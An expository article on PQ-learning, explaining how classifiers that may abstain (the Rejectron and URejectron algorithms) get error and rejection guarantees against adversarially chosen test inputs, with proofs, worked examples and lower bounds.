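# Classifiers that may abstain: learning guarantees against arbitrary adversarial test inputs

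## Why a classifier facing arbitrary inputs needs the option to abstain

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a small set of labels to an input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a lung scan. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, and learning theory proves bounds on how often they err on new inputs. The classical bounds require the new inputs to come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice they often don't. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two cases. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities caused by COVID-19 because its training data contained no cases of it. Spammers keep varying explicit images until a detector lets them through, sometimes just by laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

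A selective classifier can reject an input, or abstain, instead of predicting a label. Without this option, no useful guarantee on errors exists when an adversary can choose the inputs freely. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ-learning, a framework for guarantees on how often a selective classifier errs on the new inputs and how often it rejects ordinary ones.

### The guarantee when training and test inputs share a source

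Let X be the set of possible inputs and f the true labelling rule, which labels each input 0 or 1. The learner receives n inputs, drawn independently from a distribution P, together with their labels under f. If f could be any function, these labels would give no information about the labels of other inputs. The theory therefore assumes that f belongs to a concept class C, a set of candidate rules fixed in advance. A simple example is the class of intervals on a line, where each rule labels the points between two endpoints 1 and all others 0.

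The VC dimension d measures how rich a class C is, and is defined as the largest number of points that the rules in C can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, since intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. The setting is realizable if f belongs to C. The version space is the set of rules in C that agree with every training label, so in the realizable setting it always contains f. An empirical risk minimizer, or ERM, returns a rule in C with the fewest errors on a given labelled data set. In the realizable setting, an ERM run on the training set returns a member of the version space.

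Suppose now that the test inputs also come from P. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of P stays in the version space only if all n training inputs miss its errors, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. A class of small VC dimension d contains few rules that differ on any given sample, so probably no such bad rule stays. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) restates the standard result that the sample size needed for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The error therefore falls roughly as d/n, and an ERM attains this rate up to logarithmic factors for every P.

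### How arbitrary inputs defeat it

The bound is an average over P, so it gives no protection where P puts little or no weight. Let Q be the distribution of the test inputs. If P puts all its weight on a single point, the training data reveal only that point's label, and any fixed set of answers can be wrong under a Q that puts no weight on that point. Knowing both distributions exactly would not help. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that when P and Q have no inputs in common, the learner has no information about f on the test inputs.

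A classifier can also fail on inputs that resemble its training data. If its error rate on P is 0.1%, an adversary who finds one misclassified input can submit it repeatedly, making the error rate on Q 100%. More training data makes such inputs rarer under P, so they take longer to find, but the adversary needs only one. The same problem can arise without an adversary, as when a new disease produces a dense cluster of scans that each look unremarkable alone.

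Statisticians have long studied a milder version of the problem called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not. Their guarantees usually limit how far Q may differ from P. If Q gives no input more than B times the weight that P gives it, then a classifier's error on Q is at most B times its error on P, because each misclassified input counts at most B times as much. With B = 10, an error rate of 0.1% on P becomes at most 1% on Q. A common remedy is importance weighting, proposed by Shimodaira in 2000, which multiplies each training example by the ratio Q/P so that the weighted sample resembles the test distribution. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that much of this literature still assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. In their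 example of an unbounded ratio, P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q has density −log x, so the ratio grows without limit near 0. An adversary who repeats a single input from this range creates a more extreme case, because P gives any single point zero probability.

If a classifier must always answer, dropping the bound and assuming only that f is unchanged does not work. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben David, Lu and colleagues, proves that this covariate-shift assumption is too weak to replace the others. It also shows that reweighting can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another when the training inputs offer no way to tell the two tasks apart. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the number of samples needed can grow without bound as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two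 distributions relate and with a small class that contains a correct rule. It is also odd to rely on assumptions about Q if an opponent picks Q. The remaining option is to let the classifier abstain on some inputs.

### Intervals on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues use the class of intervals to show that the learner needs both the option to abstain and access to the unlabelled test inputs.

Abstention alone is enough when the training set contains some positive points (label 1). Everything between the leftmost and the rightmost positive point must be positive. Everything beyond the nearest negative point on either side must be negative, since an interval that reached further would contain that negative point. Only the two gaps between the outermost positive points and their negative neighbours are in doubt. A learner that rejects inputs in these gaps makes no errors, whatever Q is. It also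 rejects few ordinary inputs. A fresh point from P falls into a gap only if, once added to the sample, it becomes one of the four points that border the gaps, and the chance of this, averaged over samples, is at most 4/(n + 1).

A training set with no positive points is harder. The true interval may be empty, or it may be short and lie in any of the n + 1 gaps that the training points leave on the line. A learner that must decide before it sees the test inputs has no good option. If it rejects every gap, it rejects nearly every input drawn from P. If it accepts a gap and answers 0 there, it may be wrong on every test input, because the true interval may lie in that gap and Q may put all its weight on that interval. Answering 1 is no safer, since the gap may be entirely negative.

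The learner can resolve this problem by counting the unlabelled test inputs in each gap. It picks a number k, rejects every gap that holds more than k test inputs, and answers 0 everywhere else. The true interval contains no training point, so it lies inside a single gap. If that gap holds more than k test inputs, the learner rejects it and makes no errors. Otherwise, the learner makes at most k errors.

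With 10,000 training points, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, the error rate on the test inputs is at most 1%. At most 99 of the 10,001 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs. A typical gap carries about one ten-thousandth of P, so the learner abstains on about 1% of ordinary inputs, or between 5% and 6% if the adversary knows the training points and crowds the widest gaps. Repeating one misclassified input is no longer an effective attack, because many copies crowd the gap around it and make the learner abstain there, while a few copies add few errors.

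### The definition of PQ-learning

Formally, a selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of accepted inputs. It answers h(x) if x lies in S and rejects x otherwise. Two probabilities describe its performance:

- err_Q, the error rate on Q, is the probability that an input x from Q lies in S and h(x) ≠ f(x).
- rej_P, the rejection rate on P, is the probability that an input x from P lies outside S.

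A learner takes n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q and returns h and S. In the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues, it (ε, δ, n)-PQ-learns the class C if, for all distributions P and Q and every rule f in C,

Pr[ rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the two samples. It PQ-learns C, without further qualification, if it runs in polynomial time and achieves this for all ε and δ once n exceeds some fixed polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, use a version that bounds each of the two rates by ε separately, which changes ε by a factor of two at most.

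A learner can trivially avoid errors by rejecting everything, or avoid rejections by accepting everything. The definition is demanding because it bounds the sum of the two rates for all distributions P and Q. Whoever chooses Q may know P, f and the learner's code, though in this version not the particular training sample. Even so, Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, satisfies the error and rejection bounds for every class of finite VC dimension, and is efficient if it can call an empirical risk minimizer (ERM) for the class.

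The error rate err_Q in such a guarantee is the share of all test inputs, including rejected ones, that the classifier accepts and mislabels. If a classifier rejects 99% of Q and mislabels every input it accepts, err_Q is still only 1%. A low err_Q therefore limits the total number of mistakes that get through, but the labels on accepted inputs can still be unreliable.

The definition also leaves out the error rate on P itself, but the learner can bound it by mixing additional unlabelled inputs from P into the test sample in equal parts and running as if the mixture were Q. If the error rate on the mixture is at most ε/2, the error rates on P and Q add up to at most ε. The same method covers several test distributions at once, but the original run then needs a proportionally smaller ε.

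Not every application can supply unlabelled test inputs in advance. Some classify in batches, so they already have the inputs. Others must classify each input immediately, but a daily run over the day's images can still flag suspicious ones for later inspection. Labels for the test inputs are often unavailable. For example, an online platform may train on public messages and then have to classify private ones, which nobody is permitted to read and label.

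### Why the rejection rate refers to P

A user of the system would presumably like a bound on rej_Q, the share of test inputs it rejects. No such bound can hold for every Q, since if Q lives entirely where the training data are silent, rejecting nearly all of it is the right thing to do. What the theory can offer is a bound relative to rej_P:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. To prove the inequality, we draw x from P and then change it with probability TV(P, Q) so that the result x′ has distribution Q, which is possible by the definition of total variation distance. If the classifier rejects x′, then either it rejects x or x′ differs from x, and the probabilities of these two events add up to the right-hand side.

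The inequality can be very loose. Let Q be P restricted to one half of its inputs, with the weights doubled. The total variation distance is then 1/2, and the bound allows the classifier to reject more than half of Q. A second inequality in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper is tighter here. For any number Λ, the probability that an input from Q is rejected and also satisfies Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x) is at most Λ·rej_P, because Q's weight on those inputs is at most Λ times P's. In the example, every input satisfies the condition with Λ = 2, so the classifier rejects at most 2·rej_P of Q. Rejections are therefore frequent only where the test distribution overlaps poorly with the training distribution.

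This division is sensible for a service under attack. If half of the traffic is honest and half hostile, rej_P is the rate of false alarms among honest users, and a high rejection rate in the hostile half does them no harm. But rejection can harm people when the unfamiliar inputs are honest. Commercial programs that classify gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their makers trained them on light-skinned ones. A PQ-learner trained that way could satisfy its guarantee by rejecting most of the people its training data left out. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ-learning in such cases, and recommend a more diverse training sample, even if it costs more, or no machine learning at all.

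### Earlier forms of the reject option

The idea of letting a classifier abstain is much older than the concern with adversaries. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters spoiled by worn type or electrical noise. Chow considered two criteria, minimizing the expected loss when each outcome is assigned a loss and minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. The difficulty there is ambiguity, since a smudged character may be a c or an e and no amount of training data will settle which. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish this ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike anything in the training set. The crowded gap on the line fits neither description very well, because its points have definite labels,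 may lie very close to training points, and can be detected only by how many of them there are.

Learning theory has also studied a much stricter form of abstention. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, called a learner reliable if its output never misclassifies anything, and useful if it rarely answers "I don't know". Their method keeps every rule consistent with the training examples (the version space) and answers only where all these rules agree. In one of their illustrations, a program has learned the tax concept of a dependent from examples, but those examples may not have included an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. The program should then answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

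Forbidding all errors proved impractical. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, showed that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles reliably and usefully. The intervals suggest why. After a sample with no positive points, a tiny rectangle could surround any point not yet seen, so a learner that may never err has to reject every unseen point. Even favourable distributions can require many examples. Hopkins and colleagues proved that for linear separators, with inputs uniform on a ball in m dimensions, the number of labelled examples needed for a rejection rate of ε grows as (1/ε)^((m+1)/2), up to logarithmic factors. In ten dimensions, cutting the rejection rate tenfold multiplies the sample by about 300,000, whereas ordinary learning, which allows a small error, needs only about ten times as many examples to cut its error rate tenfold. By the early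 1990s most researchers had given up the zero-error model for the ordinary one, although El-Yaniv and Wiener later revived it as perfect selective classification.

Both lines of work mostly assumed that P and Q were the same. PQ-learning drops that assumption, which makes the task harder, but it also tolerates a small error rate, which makes the task easier. This tolerance lets the learner answer 0 in thousands of uncertain gaps after seeing an all-negative sample, because it is allowed to be wrong in one that few test inputs reach.

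### The rule must stay the same

Everything above assumes that the same rule f labels both the training and the test inputs. This is reasonable in some applications. Liu and colleagues mention hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, but where symptoms relate to disease in the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues cite United States law on illegal images, under which an image's status depends only on the image itself, not on who uploads it or through which channel. If the law changes between training and testing, however, f changes too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

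Abstention gives no protection when the correct labels change but the inputs do not. Rivest and Sloan's simplified definition of a dependent includes an income limit of $1,900. Suppose a program learns the concept from people's actual incomes, and the tax authority then raises the limit to $2,500. A relative who earns $2,000 and meets the other conditions now counts as a dependent. The test inputs may still follow exactly the same distribution as the training inputs, so comparing the two cannot reveal the change. The program will classify such people instead of abstaining, and it will mislabel them. Only new labels would show the mistake.

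## Rejectron: choosing what to reject from an unlabelled test set

Goldwasser and colleagues describe an easy way to choose the accepted set S when the learner knows P and Q exactly. The learner accepts an input x if Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε and rejects it otherwise. Every rejected input then has P(x) < ε·Q(x), so the total probability of the rejected inputs under P is less than ε. On the accepted inputs, a classifier's error under Q is at most 1/ε times its error under P. A classifier with an error rate of ε² on P would therefore achieve rej_P + err_Q ≤ 2ε.

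The learner has only samples and can rarely work out the weights from them. Suppose P and Q are either both uniform over X or each uniform over one of two disjoint random halves of X. Until the number of samples approaches the square root of the size of X, hardly any input turns up twice, and the two cases look the same. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so telling the cases apart would take around 2^392 samples. Rejectron avoids estimating weights by searching the concept class for rules that fit the training data as well as h does but label many of the test inputs differently.

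### The algorithm

Rejectron takes n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance ε. In the realizable setting it works as follows.

1. Fit h to the training data with an ERM, which leaves no training errors. Accept all of X for now.
2. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the n test inputs, reject every input in X on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.
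4. Otherwise stop, and return h with the current accepted set.

Each pass through step 3 removes more than εn test inputs from the accepted set, so there are fewer than 1/ε passes. With ε = 1%, the algorithm collects at most 99 alternative rules c₁, …, c_T. The final set S consists of the inputs on which h and all these alternatives agree. S may be infinite, but the learner only has to store the T + 1 rules. To classify a new input, it evaluates all of them, answers if they agree and abstains otherwise.

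Rivest and Sloan's learner required agreement from the whole version space, but Rejectron checks only the members that disagree with its chosen classifier on many test inputs, so it avoids rejecting nearly everything after an uninformative training sample. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) calls such classifiers validators and uses them to decide when a system that takes a sequence of actions should halt.

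The counting method for intervals in the previous section is a special case of Rejectron with k = εn. If all training points are negative and h outputs 0 everywhere, the alternative that disagrees with h most often is an interval that covers the test inputs in the most crowded gap. Rejectron therefore rejects the crowded gaps one after another.

### An example with thresholds

An even simpler class is thresholds on a line, where each rule labels points below some number θ as 0 and the rest as 1. Its VC dimension is 1. Suppose there are ten training points. Five have label 0, and the largest of these is at 3. The other five have label 1, and the smallest is at 7. Any threshold above 3 and up to 7 fits these data. Suppose the ERM returns h with its threshold at 7, so h labels every point between 3 and 7 as 0. There are ten test points, and ε = 0.2.

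Suppose first that four of the test points lie in the gap, at 4, 4.5, 5 and 6. A rule c with its threshold just above 3 agrees with h on all the training points but labels these four test points 1. The two rules disagree on 40% of the test set, which is more than ε, so Rejectron rejects everything between their thresholds. A threshold at 4 would work equally well for c, and Rejectron would then still accept inputs between 3 and 4, where there are no test points. In the next round, all thresholds that fit the data agree on the six remaining test points, so the algorithm stops. It makes no errors on this test set and rejects four inputs. If the true threshold is 7, the learner has rejected four inputs that h labelled correctly, but it could not have determined this from its data.

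Suppose instead that only one test point lies in the gap. No alternative disagrees with h on more than 10% of the test set, so the algorithm stops at once and accepts everything. It labels the point in the gap 0, which is wrong if the true threshold lies at or below that point, so it makes at most one error in ten. With two points in the gap, the disagreement is exactly 20% and Rejectron still accepts them, but with three it starts to reject.

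Training a single threshold to separate test inputs from training inputs, and rejecting whatever is clearly a test input, would not work here. No single threshold can separate the four points in the gap from the training points, because there are training points on both sides. Two thresholds that disagree enclose the gap exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point with linear separators in the plane. Two lines that both fit the training labels can disagree about a whole dense cluster of test inputs near some negative training points, even though it may be impossible to cut off that cluster with one line.

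### Finding the alternative with one ERM call

Goldwasser and colleagues reduce step 2, finding the largest disagreement over the whole version space, to a single call to the same ERM that produced h, on an artificial data set. This data set contains every training input n + 1 times, with the label that h gives it, and every accepted test input once, with the opposite of h's label.

In the threshold example, the first such data set has 120 entries: 11 copies of each of the ten training points and one copy of each of the ten test points. With four test points in the gap, the rule h makes ten errors on these data, because all the test labels are flipped. A rule with its threshold just above 3 matches the flipped labels of the four gap points and makes six errors. A threshold at 3 or below would mislabel at least one training point and so make at least 11 errors, one for each copy. The ERM therefore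 returns the rule with its threshold just above 3, as Rejectron requires.

The argument is the same for any class. A rule's errors on the artificial data are

(n + 1) × (training inputs on which it disagrees with h) + (accepted test inputs on which it agrees with h).

The rule h makes at most n errors, so a rule that disagrees with h on even one training input can't make the fewest errors. Among the rules that agree with h on all the training inputs, the one with the fewest errors disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.

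With 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, the repetition produces a data set of about 100 million entries, although an ERM algorithm that accepts weighted examples needs to store each input only once. Exact ERM is a bigger obstacle because it is intractable for many classes, so later work replaces it with weaker learners.

### What the adversary may do

Rejectron has two guarantees, one for the test set it was given and one for future inputs. The first applies in the transductive setting, where the learner sees all the unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to reject. A white-box adversary composes the test set directly, so there is no distribution Q. The order of moves is as follows.

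1. The learner receives n labelled training inputs drawn from P and fits h.
2. Nature draws another n inputs from P, the honest sample z.
3. The adversary sees the training data, z, f, h and the learner's code. It replaces as many inputs in z as it likes, with whatever it likes, and submits the result as the test set.
4. The learner sees the test set without labels and chooses S.

Two rates again measure performance. The error rate is the share of the n submitted inputs that the learner accepts and mislabels. The rejection rate is the share of the honest sample z that falls outside S, including inputs the adversary replaced.

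The learner sees the whole test set, but the inputs have no labels, and nothing marks the ones that the adversary has replaced. In the threshold example, the learner can see that four points lie in the gap, but it can't tell whether their labels are 0 or 1, or whether the adversary put them there.

A reviewer of Goldwasser and colleagues' paper objected that an adversary who knows h should also be assumed to know S, and would then pick inputs inside it. The adversary can't literally do this, since S doesn't exist until the test set has been submitted. But if the ERM is deterministic, so is Rejectron, and the adversary can run it on any candidate test set, see which S would result and keep searching for a better attack. The guarantee covers this because it holds for all possible test sets at once.

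The reviewer's worry does apply to an attacker who changes the inputs after S is fixed. A system that computes S once and keeps using it has no protection against such an attacker, who can look for a mistake inside S and repeat it. Running Rejectron again on each new batch makes the bound on errors hold for every batch. If the rejection bound fails with probability at most δ for one batch, it fails for at least one of k batches with probability at most kδ.

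### The transductive guarantee and its proof

Set

ε* = √( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

and run Rejectron with tolerance ε*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every distribution P and every rule f in C, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and the honest sample. Whatever test set the adversary submits, the error rate on it is at most ε* and the rejection rate on z is at most ε*.

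For thresholds, with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, ε* is about 5.4%. For the ten-point example, the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee is vacuous there and the example only shows how the algorithm works.

Because h makes no training errors, it agrees with the true rule f on all the training inputs, so f is among the alternatives searched in step 2 of every round. If h accepted and mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with h on exactly those inputs, and the algorithm could not stop. So when it stops, the error rate on the test set is at most ε. The learner doesn't need to find out which alternative is f. This proof of the error bound uses no probability and assumes nothing about where the test inputs came from.

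The proof for rejections starts with the fact that Rejectron never rejects a training input, since every alternative it uses agrees with h on all of them. The training sample and the honest sample both come from P, so a set that contains all of one should contain most of the other. Drawing these samples is equivalent to drawing 2n inputs from P and splitting them at random into two halves. Suppose a set S, fixed before the split, leaves out s of the 2n inputs. S contains the whole training sample only if all s of those inputs land in the honest sample. The first lands there with probability 1/2, and each further one with probability below 1/2, so the chance that all s do is at most 2^(−s). If s is 100, this is less than one in 10^30.

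However, S is not fixed in advance. The algorithm chooses it in response to the test set, and the adversary chooses the test set after seeing both samples. The proof therefore has to cover every set that Rejectron could possibly return. Each is determined by h and at most T alternatives from C. By a classical result called Sauer's lemma, the rules in a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most about (2n)^d ways, so there are at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) ways in which the possible sets can divide the 2n inputs into accepted and rejected ones. Multiplying this number by 2^(−s) bounds the chance that any of them contains the whole training sample and leaves out s honest inputs. Since T + 1 is at most 2/ε, the rejection rate on z is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

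(1/n)·( (2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ).

For the same reason, knowing the honest sample doesn't help the adversary. Any test set it submits can only lead Rejectron to one of the sets already counted.

The tolerance ε therefore trades errors against rejections. A smaller ε means fewer errors but allows more alternatives, which makes the possible sets more varied and weakens the bound on rejections. Halving ε roughly doubles that bound. The value ε* balances errors and rejections, which is why its main term shrinks like √(d/n) rather than d/n, the rate in ordinary learning. For some classes, no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

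An adversary gains nothing by adding correctly labelled examples to the training set. These examples shrink the version space, but the true classifier f stays in it. The bounds remain the same in terms of the n original examples, as long as the learner repeats each training input more times than there are examples in the enlarged training set.

### False rejections

The rejection rate on z includes some inputs that the adversary has replaced. A user will care more about false rejections, which are inputs that the adversary left unchanged but the learner rejected. Each of these is in z and outside S, so the number of false rejections divided by n is at most the rejection rate on z, which is at most ε*.

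With 10,000 test inputs and a bound of 5.4%, as before, an adversary who replaces 3,000 inputs leaves 7,000 honest ones, of which the learner rejects at most 541. Even if it also rejects every replaced input, it rejects at most 3,541 in total. In general, the share of test inputs rejected is at most the rejection rate on z plus the share that the adversary changed. This is the counterpart of the earlier inequality with the total variation distance. If the adversary replaces everything, the inequality places no limit on rejections, and Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, notes that the algorithm may abstain on the whole test set.

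The false-rejection bound is a fraction of all n inputs rather than of the honest ones, which matters when honest inputs are rare. If the adversary replaces 9,500 inputs and leaves 500, the learner can reject all 500 and still satisfy a bound of 541. The adversary sees z and may choose to leave exactly the inputs it expects the learner to reject. PQ-learning is better for honest users in this respect, because the adversary cannot choose which of their inputs remain.

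### The guarantee for future inputs

Rejectron's output can also classify inputs that were not in the test set, as long as they come from the same source. Suppose that the n test inputs are independent draws from a distribution Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where now ε* = √( (8d/n)·ln(2n) ) + (8/n)·ln(16/δ).

Rejectron runs as before, but with this larger ε* as its tolerance. Since rej_P + err_Q is at most 3ε*, and ε* falls towards zero as n grows, Rejectron is a PQ-learner whenever it has an efficient ERM.

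The proof reuses the transductive one. The error rate on the test sample is at most ε* with certainty, but the learner used that sample to choose S, so the bound must be shown to carry over to Q. The same kind of counting over all possible accepted sets shows that probably none of them has an error rate of at most ε* on the sample and more than 2ε* on Q. S also contains every training input. Because the possible accepted sets are limited in variety, one that contains n draws from P probably contains nearly all of P, so the learner rejects few inputs from P.

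The constants are worse than in the transductive case. For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the theorem bounds rej_P by 9.5% and err_Q by 19%. With a million inputs of each kind, the bounds are about 1.1% and 2.2%.

In the definition of PQ-learning, the adversary chooses Q without knowing the training sample. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their analysis extends to an adversary who knows h when choosing Q, but they omit this version because it makes the notation cumbersome. The test inputs must still be drawn independently from Q.

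Someone who deploys the system can check part of the guarantee without labels by setting aside some inputs from P and counting how many the finished classifier rejects. The same method gives the rejection rate on Q. Checking err_Q would require labels for test inputs.

### When the training labels contain mistakes

Both guarantees depend on h agreeing with f on every training input, which a single wrong label can prevent. If h fits the wrong label, it disagrees with f on that input, and the n + 1 copies of the input prevent the ERM from ever returning f. The algorithm may then stop while h still misclassifies many accepted test inputs.

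If the label errors are random, the learner can correct them before running Rejectron. In the Massart noise model, each label is wrong with a probability that may vary from input to input but never exceeds some η below 1/2. Goldwasser and colleagues fit a preliminary rule to a separate, much larger noisy sample and use it to relabel the n training inputs. With high probability, this rule labels all n inputs correctly. But the size of the extra sample must grow as d·n²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²), so n = 10,000 requires at least hundreds of millions of extra labelled examples.

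Relabelling doesn't help if no rule in the class fits the data even without noise. The learner then has to repeat the training inputs fewer times, so that an alternative can disagree with h on a few of them if it disagrees on enough test inputs. As a result, Rejectron may reject some of its own training inputs, and its guarantees are weaker.

### URejectron: choosing what to reject without labels

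Goldwasser and colleagues also give an unsupervised version called URejectron, which chooses S without using labels. In each round it looks for two rules c and c′ in C that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on as many accepted test inputs as possible. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, URejectron rejects every input on which they disagree and continues. Otherwise it stops and returns S. The classifier h comes from a separate ERM run on the labelled training data.

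The proof is almost the same. The rules h and f agree on all the training inputs, so they form one of the pairs that URejectron checks, and it cannot stop while they disagree on too many accepted test inputs. The transductive theorem holds with the same ε*, and it holds for all rules f in C simultaneously because S does not depend on the labels. A hospital could compute one accepted set for a batch of scans and use it for several diagnoses, as long as the true rule for each belongs to C. URejectron can also accompany a separately trained classifier with more than two labels, although the theorem covers only rules from C that fit the training data.

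This flexibility requires a stronger oracle. The learner now builds the artificial data set from n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled 0, and the accepted test inputs, labelled 1. It then needs an ERM for the class of disagreements, in which each function is 1 where two given rules from C differ and 0 elsewhere. This is easy for thresholds, because two thresholds differ on an interval, but for linear separators the ERM has to position two boundaries at once.

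URejectron may also reject inputs whose labels are certain. Suppose two of the training points in the threshold example lie at 1 and 2, with none between them, and four test points fall between 1 and 2. Both training points have label 0, and every threshold that fits the labels lies above 3, so the four test points must also have label 0. Rejectron accepts them. URejectron ignores the labels, so it can use one threshold just above 1 and another at 2. These two agree on all ten training points and disagree on the four test points, so URejectron rejects those four. It would also reject four test points beyond the largest training point, whose label is certainly 1. The bound on rejections of ordinary inputs is no worse than Rejectron's, because P probably puts little weight on intervals without training points. The unnecessary rejections mainly affect users whose inputs are unlike the training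 data.

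## How low error and rejection can be pushed together

In the interval example with 10,000 negative training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, rejecting every gap with more than k = 100 test inputs gave at most 1% errors and about 1% rejections. Lowering k to 10 cuts the error limit to 0.1%, but up to 909 gaps, which together contain about 9% of P, can then be rejected. If k is 1,000, the error limit rises to 10% and at most nine gaps are rejected, or about 0.1% of P. The two rates multiply to about 1/n in all three cases.

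### The trade-off curve

Rejectron has the same kind of trade-off for every class of finite VC dimension d. When its error rate on Q is limited to order ε, its rejection rate on P is limited to order d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors. The previous section gave the proof for the transductive setting, where the limits are ε for errors and about 2d·log₂(2n)/(nε) for rejections. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the rejection limit is 35% when ε is 1% and 1.8% when ε is 20%. The error and rejection limits are equal when ε is 5.9%.

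Because the limits meet at an ε of order √(d/n), halving both takes roughly four times as much data.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the error bound for future inputs from Q only for tolerances at or above roughly the balance point. With a smaller tolerance, the possible accepted sets are too varied for a sample of n test inputs to show that a low error rate on the sample carries over to Q.

### How much data the bound requires

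The table shows the previous section's bound for future inputs, rej_P ≤ ε* and err_Q ≤ 2ε*, for d = 10 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the classical error bound, (2/n)·(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)), which applies when P and Q are the same and the rule fits all its training labels.

| Training inputs, and as many test inputs | Limit on rej_P | Limit on err_Q | Error limit in ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
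| 10,000 | 29% | 57% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 20% | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.043% |

The bound requires about 14 million inputs of each kind to guarantee 1% rejections and 2% errors, while the classical bound guarantees 1% errors with about 33,000.

Ten is a very small VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of adjustable weights, which can number in the millions or billions. For d = 1 million, ε* stays above 100% until there are about 157 million inputs of each kind, and it reaches 10% at about 20 billion. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for most neural networks in use. Abstention may still work for them, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible P, Q and f, but relying on it would require other evidence.

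### Why no learner can do much better

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which no learner, however much computation it uses, can keep the expected value of rej_P + err_Q below a constant times √(d/n).

Here is their construction for d = 10 and n = 8,000. P is uniform over the integers from 1 to 64,000, and Q is uniform over the first 800. Each rule in the class labels exactly ten integers 1 and all others 0. The true rule has its ten positive integers at random places among the first 800. Any given integer appears in the training sample with probability below 1/8, so with probability at least one half, the sample misses at least 400 of the 800 integers and at least five of the ten positives. The learner knows nothing that would distinguish one missed integer from another, so it can do no better than to treat them all alike. It has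 three options:

- If it rejects them, it rejects at least 400/64,000 of P, or 0.625%.
- If it answers 0, it errs on at least 5/800 of Q, also 0.625%.
- If it answers 1, it errs on nearly half of Q or more.

In general, Q is uniform over the first √(8dn) integers. With this many integers, rejecting them all and answering 0 give the same loss, √(d/(32n)). If Q covered fewer, rejecting them all would give the smaller loss, and if it covered more, answering 0 would. Since the sample misses this many integers at least half the time, the expected sum is at least half of √(d/(32n)).

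An ordinary learner would answer 0 with almost no error under P, because the ten positives together make up less than 0.02% of P. But Q makes each of them 80 times as likely. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes the same dilemma, in which a PQ-learner has to risk either false rejections or errors of order √(d/n) on such inputs. A learner that incurs a fixed loss for each abstention avoids this limit, because it does not have to tell whether an input came from P or Q.

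More unlabelled test data would not help. In the interval example, a gap crowded with test inputs was a warning, but here all 800 integers are equally common under Q, wherever the positives are. Even a learner that knew Q exactly would learn nothing from it about the labels. The learner can locate the positives only from labelled examples, and it needs at least on the order of d/ε² of them to bring the sum down to ε.

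The two bounds have the same rate, but their values are far apart. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the upper bound allows rej_P + err_Q to be as high as 86%, while the lower bound only rules out an expected sum below 0.28%. The true optimum could lie anywhere between. The lower-bound construction also uses a different P and Q for each n, so it does not show that learning stays this slow on any fixed pair of distributions.

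The lower bound applies to intervals, because an interval can contain a single integer (the case d = 1), but not to every class. For thresholds, a learner can always reject the whole gap between the largest training point with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. It then makes no errors under any Q and, by the same argument as for intervals with positive training points, rejects at most 2/(n + 1) of P on average. The sum of the two rates is therefore of order 1/n, as in ordinary learning.

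### Small test batches

In the transductive setting, where an adversary composes the test set, the number of test inputs also limits how low the two rates can go. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes, with n training inputs and m test inputs, the expected sum of the error and rejection rates is at least of order √(d/min(m, n)). Keeping that sum below ε for these classes therefore requires at least order d/ε² training inputs and as many test inputs.

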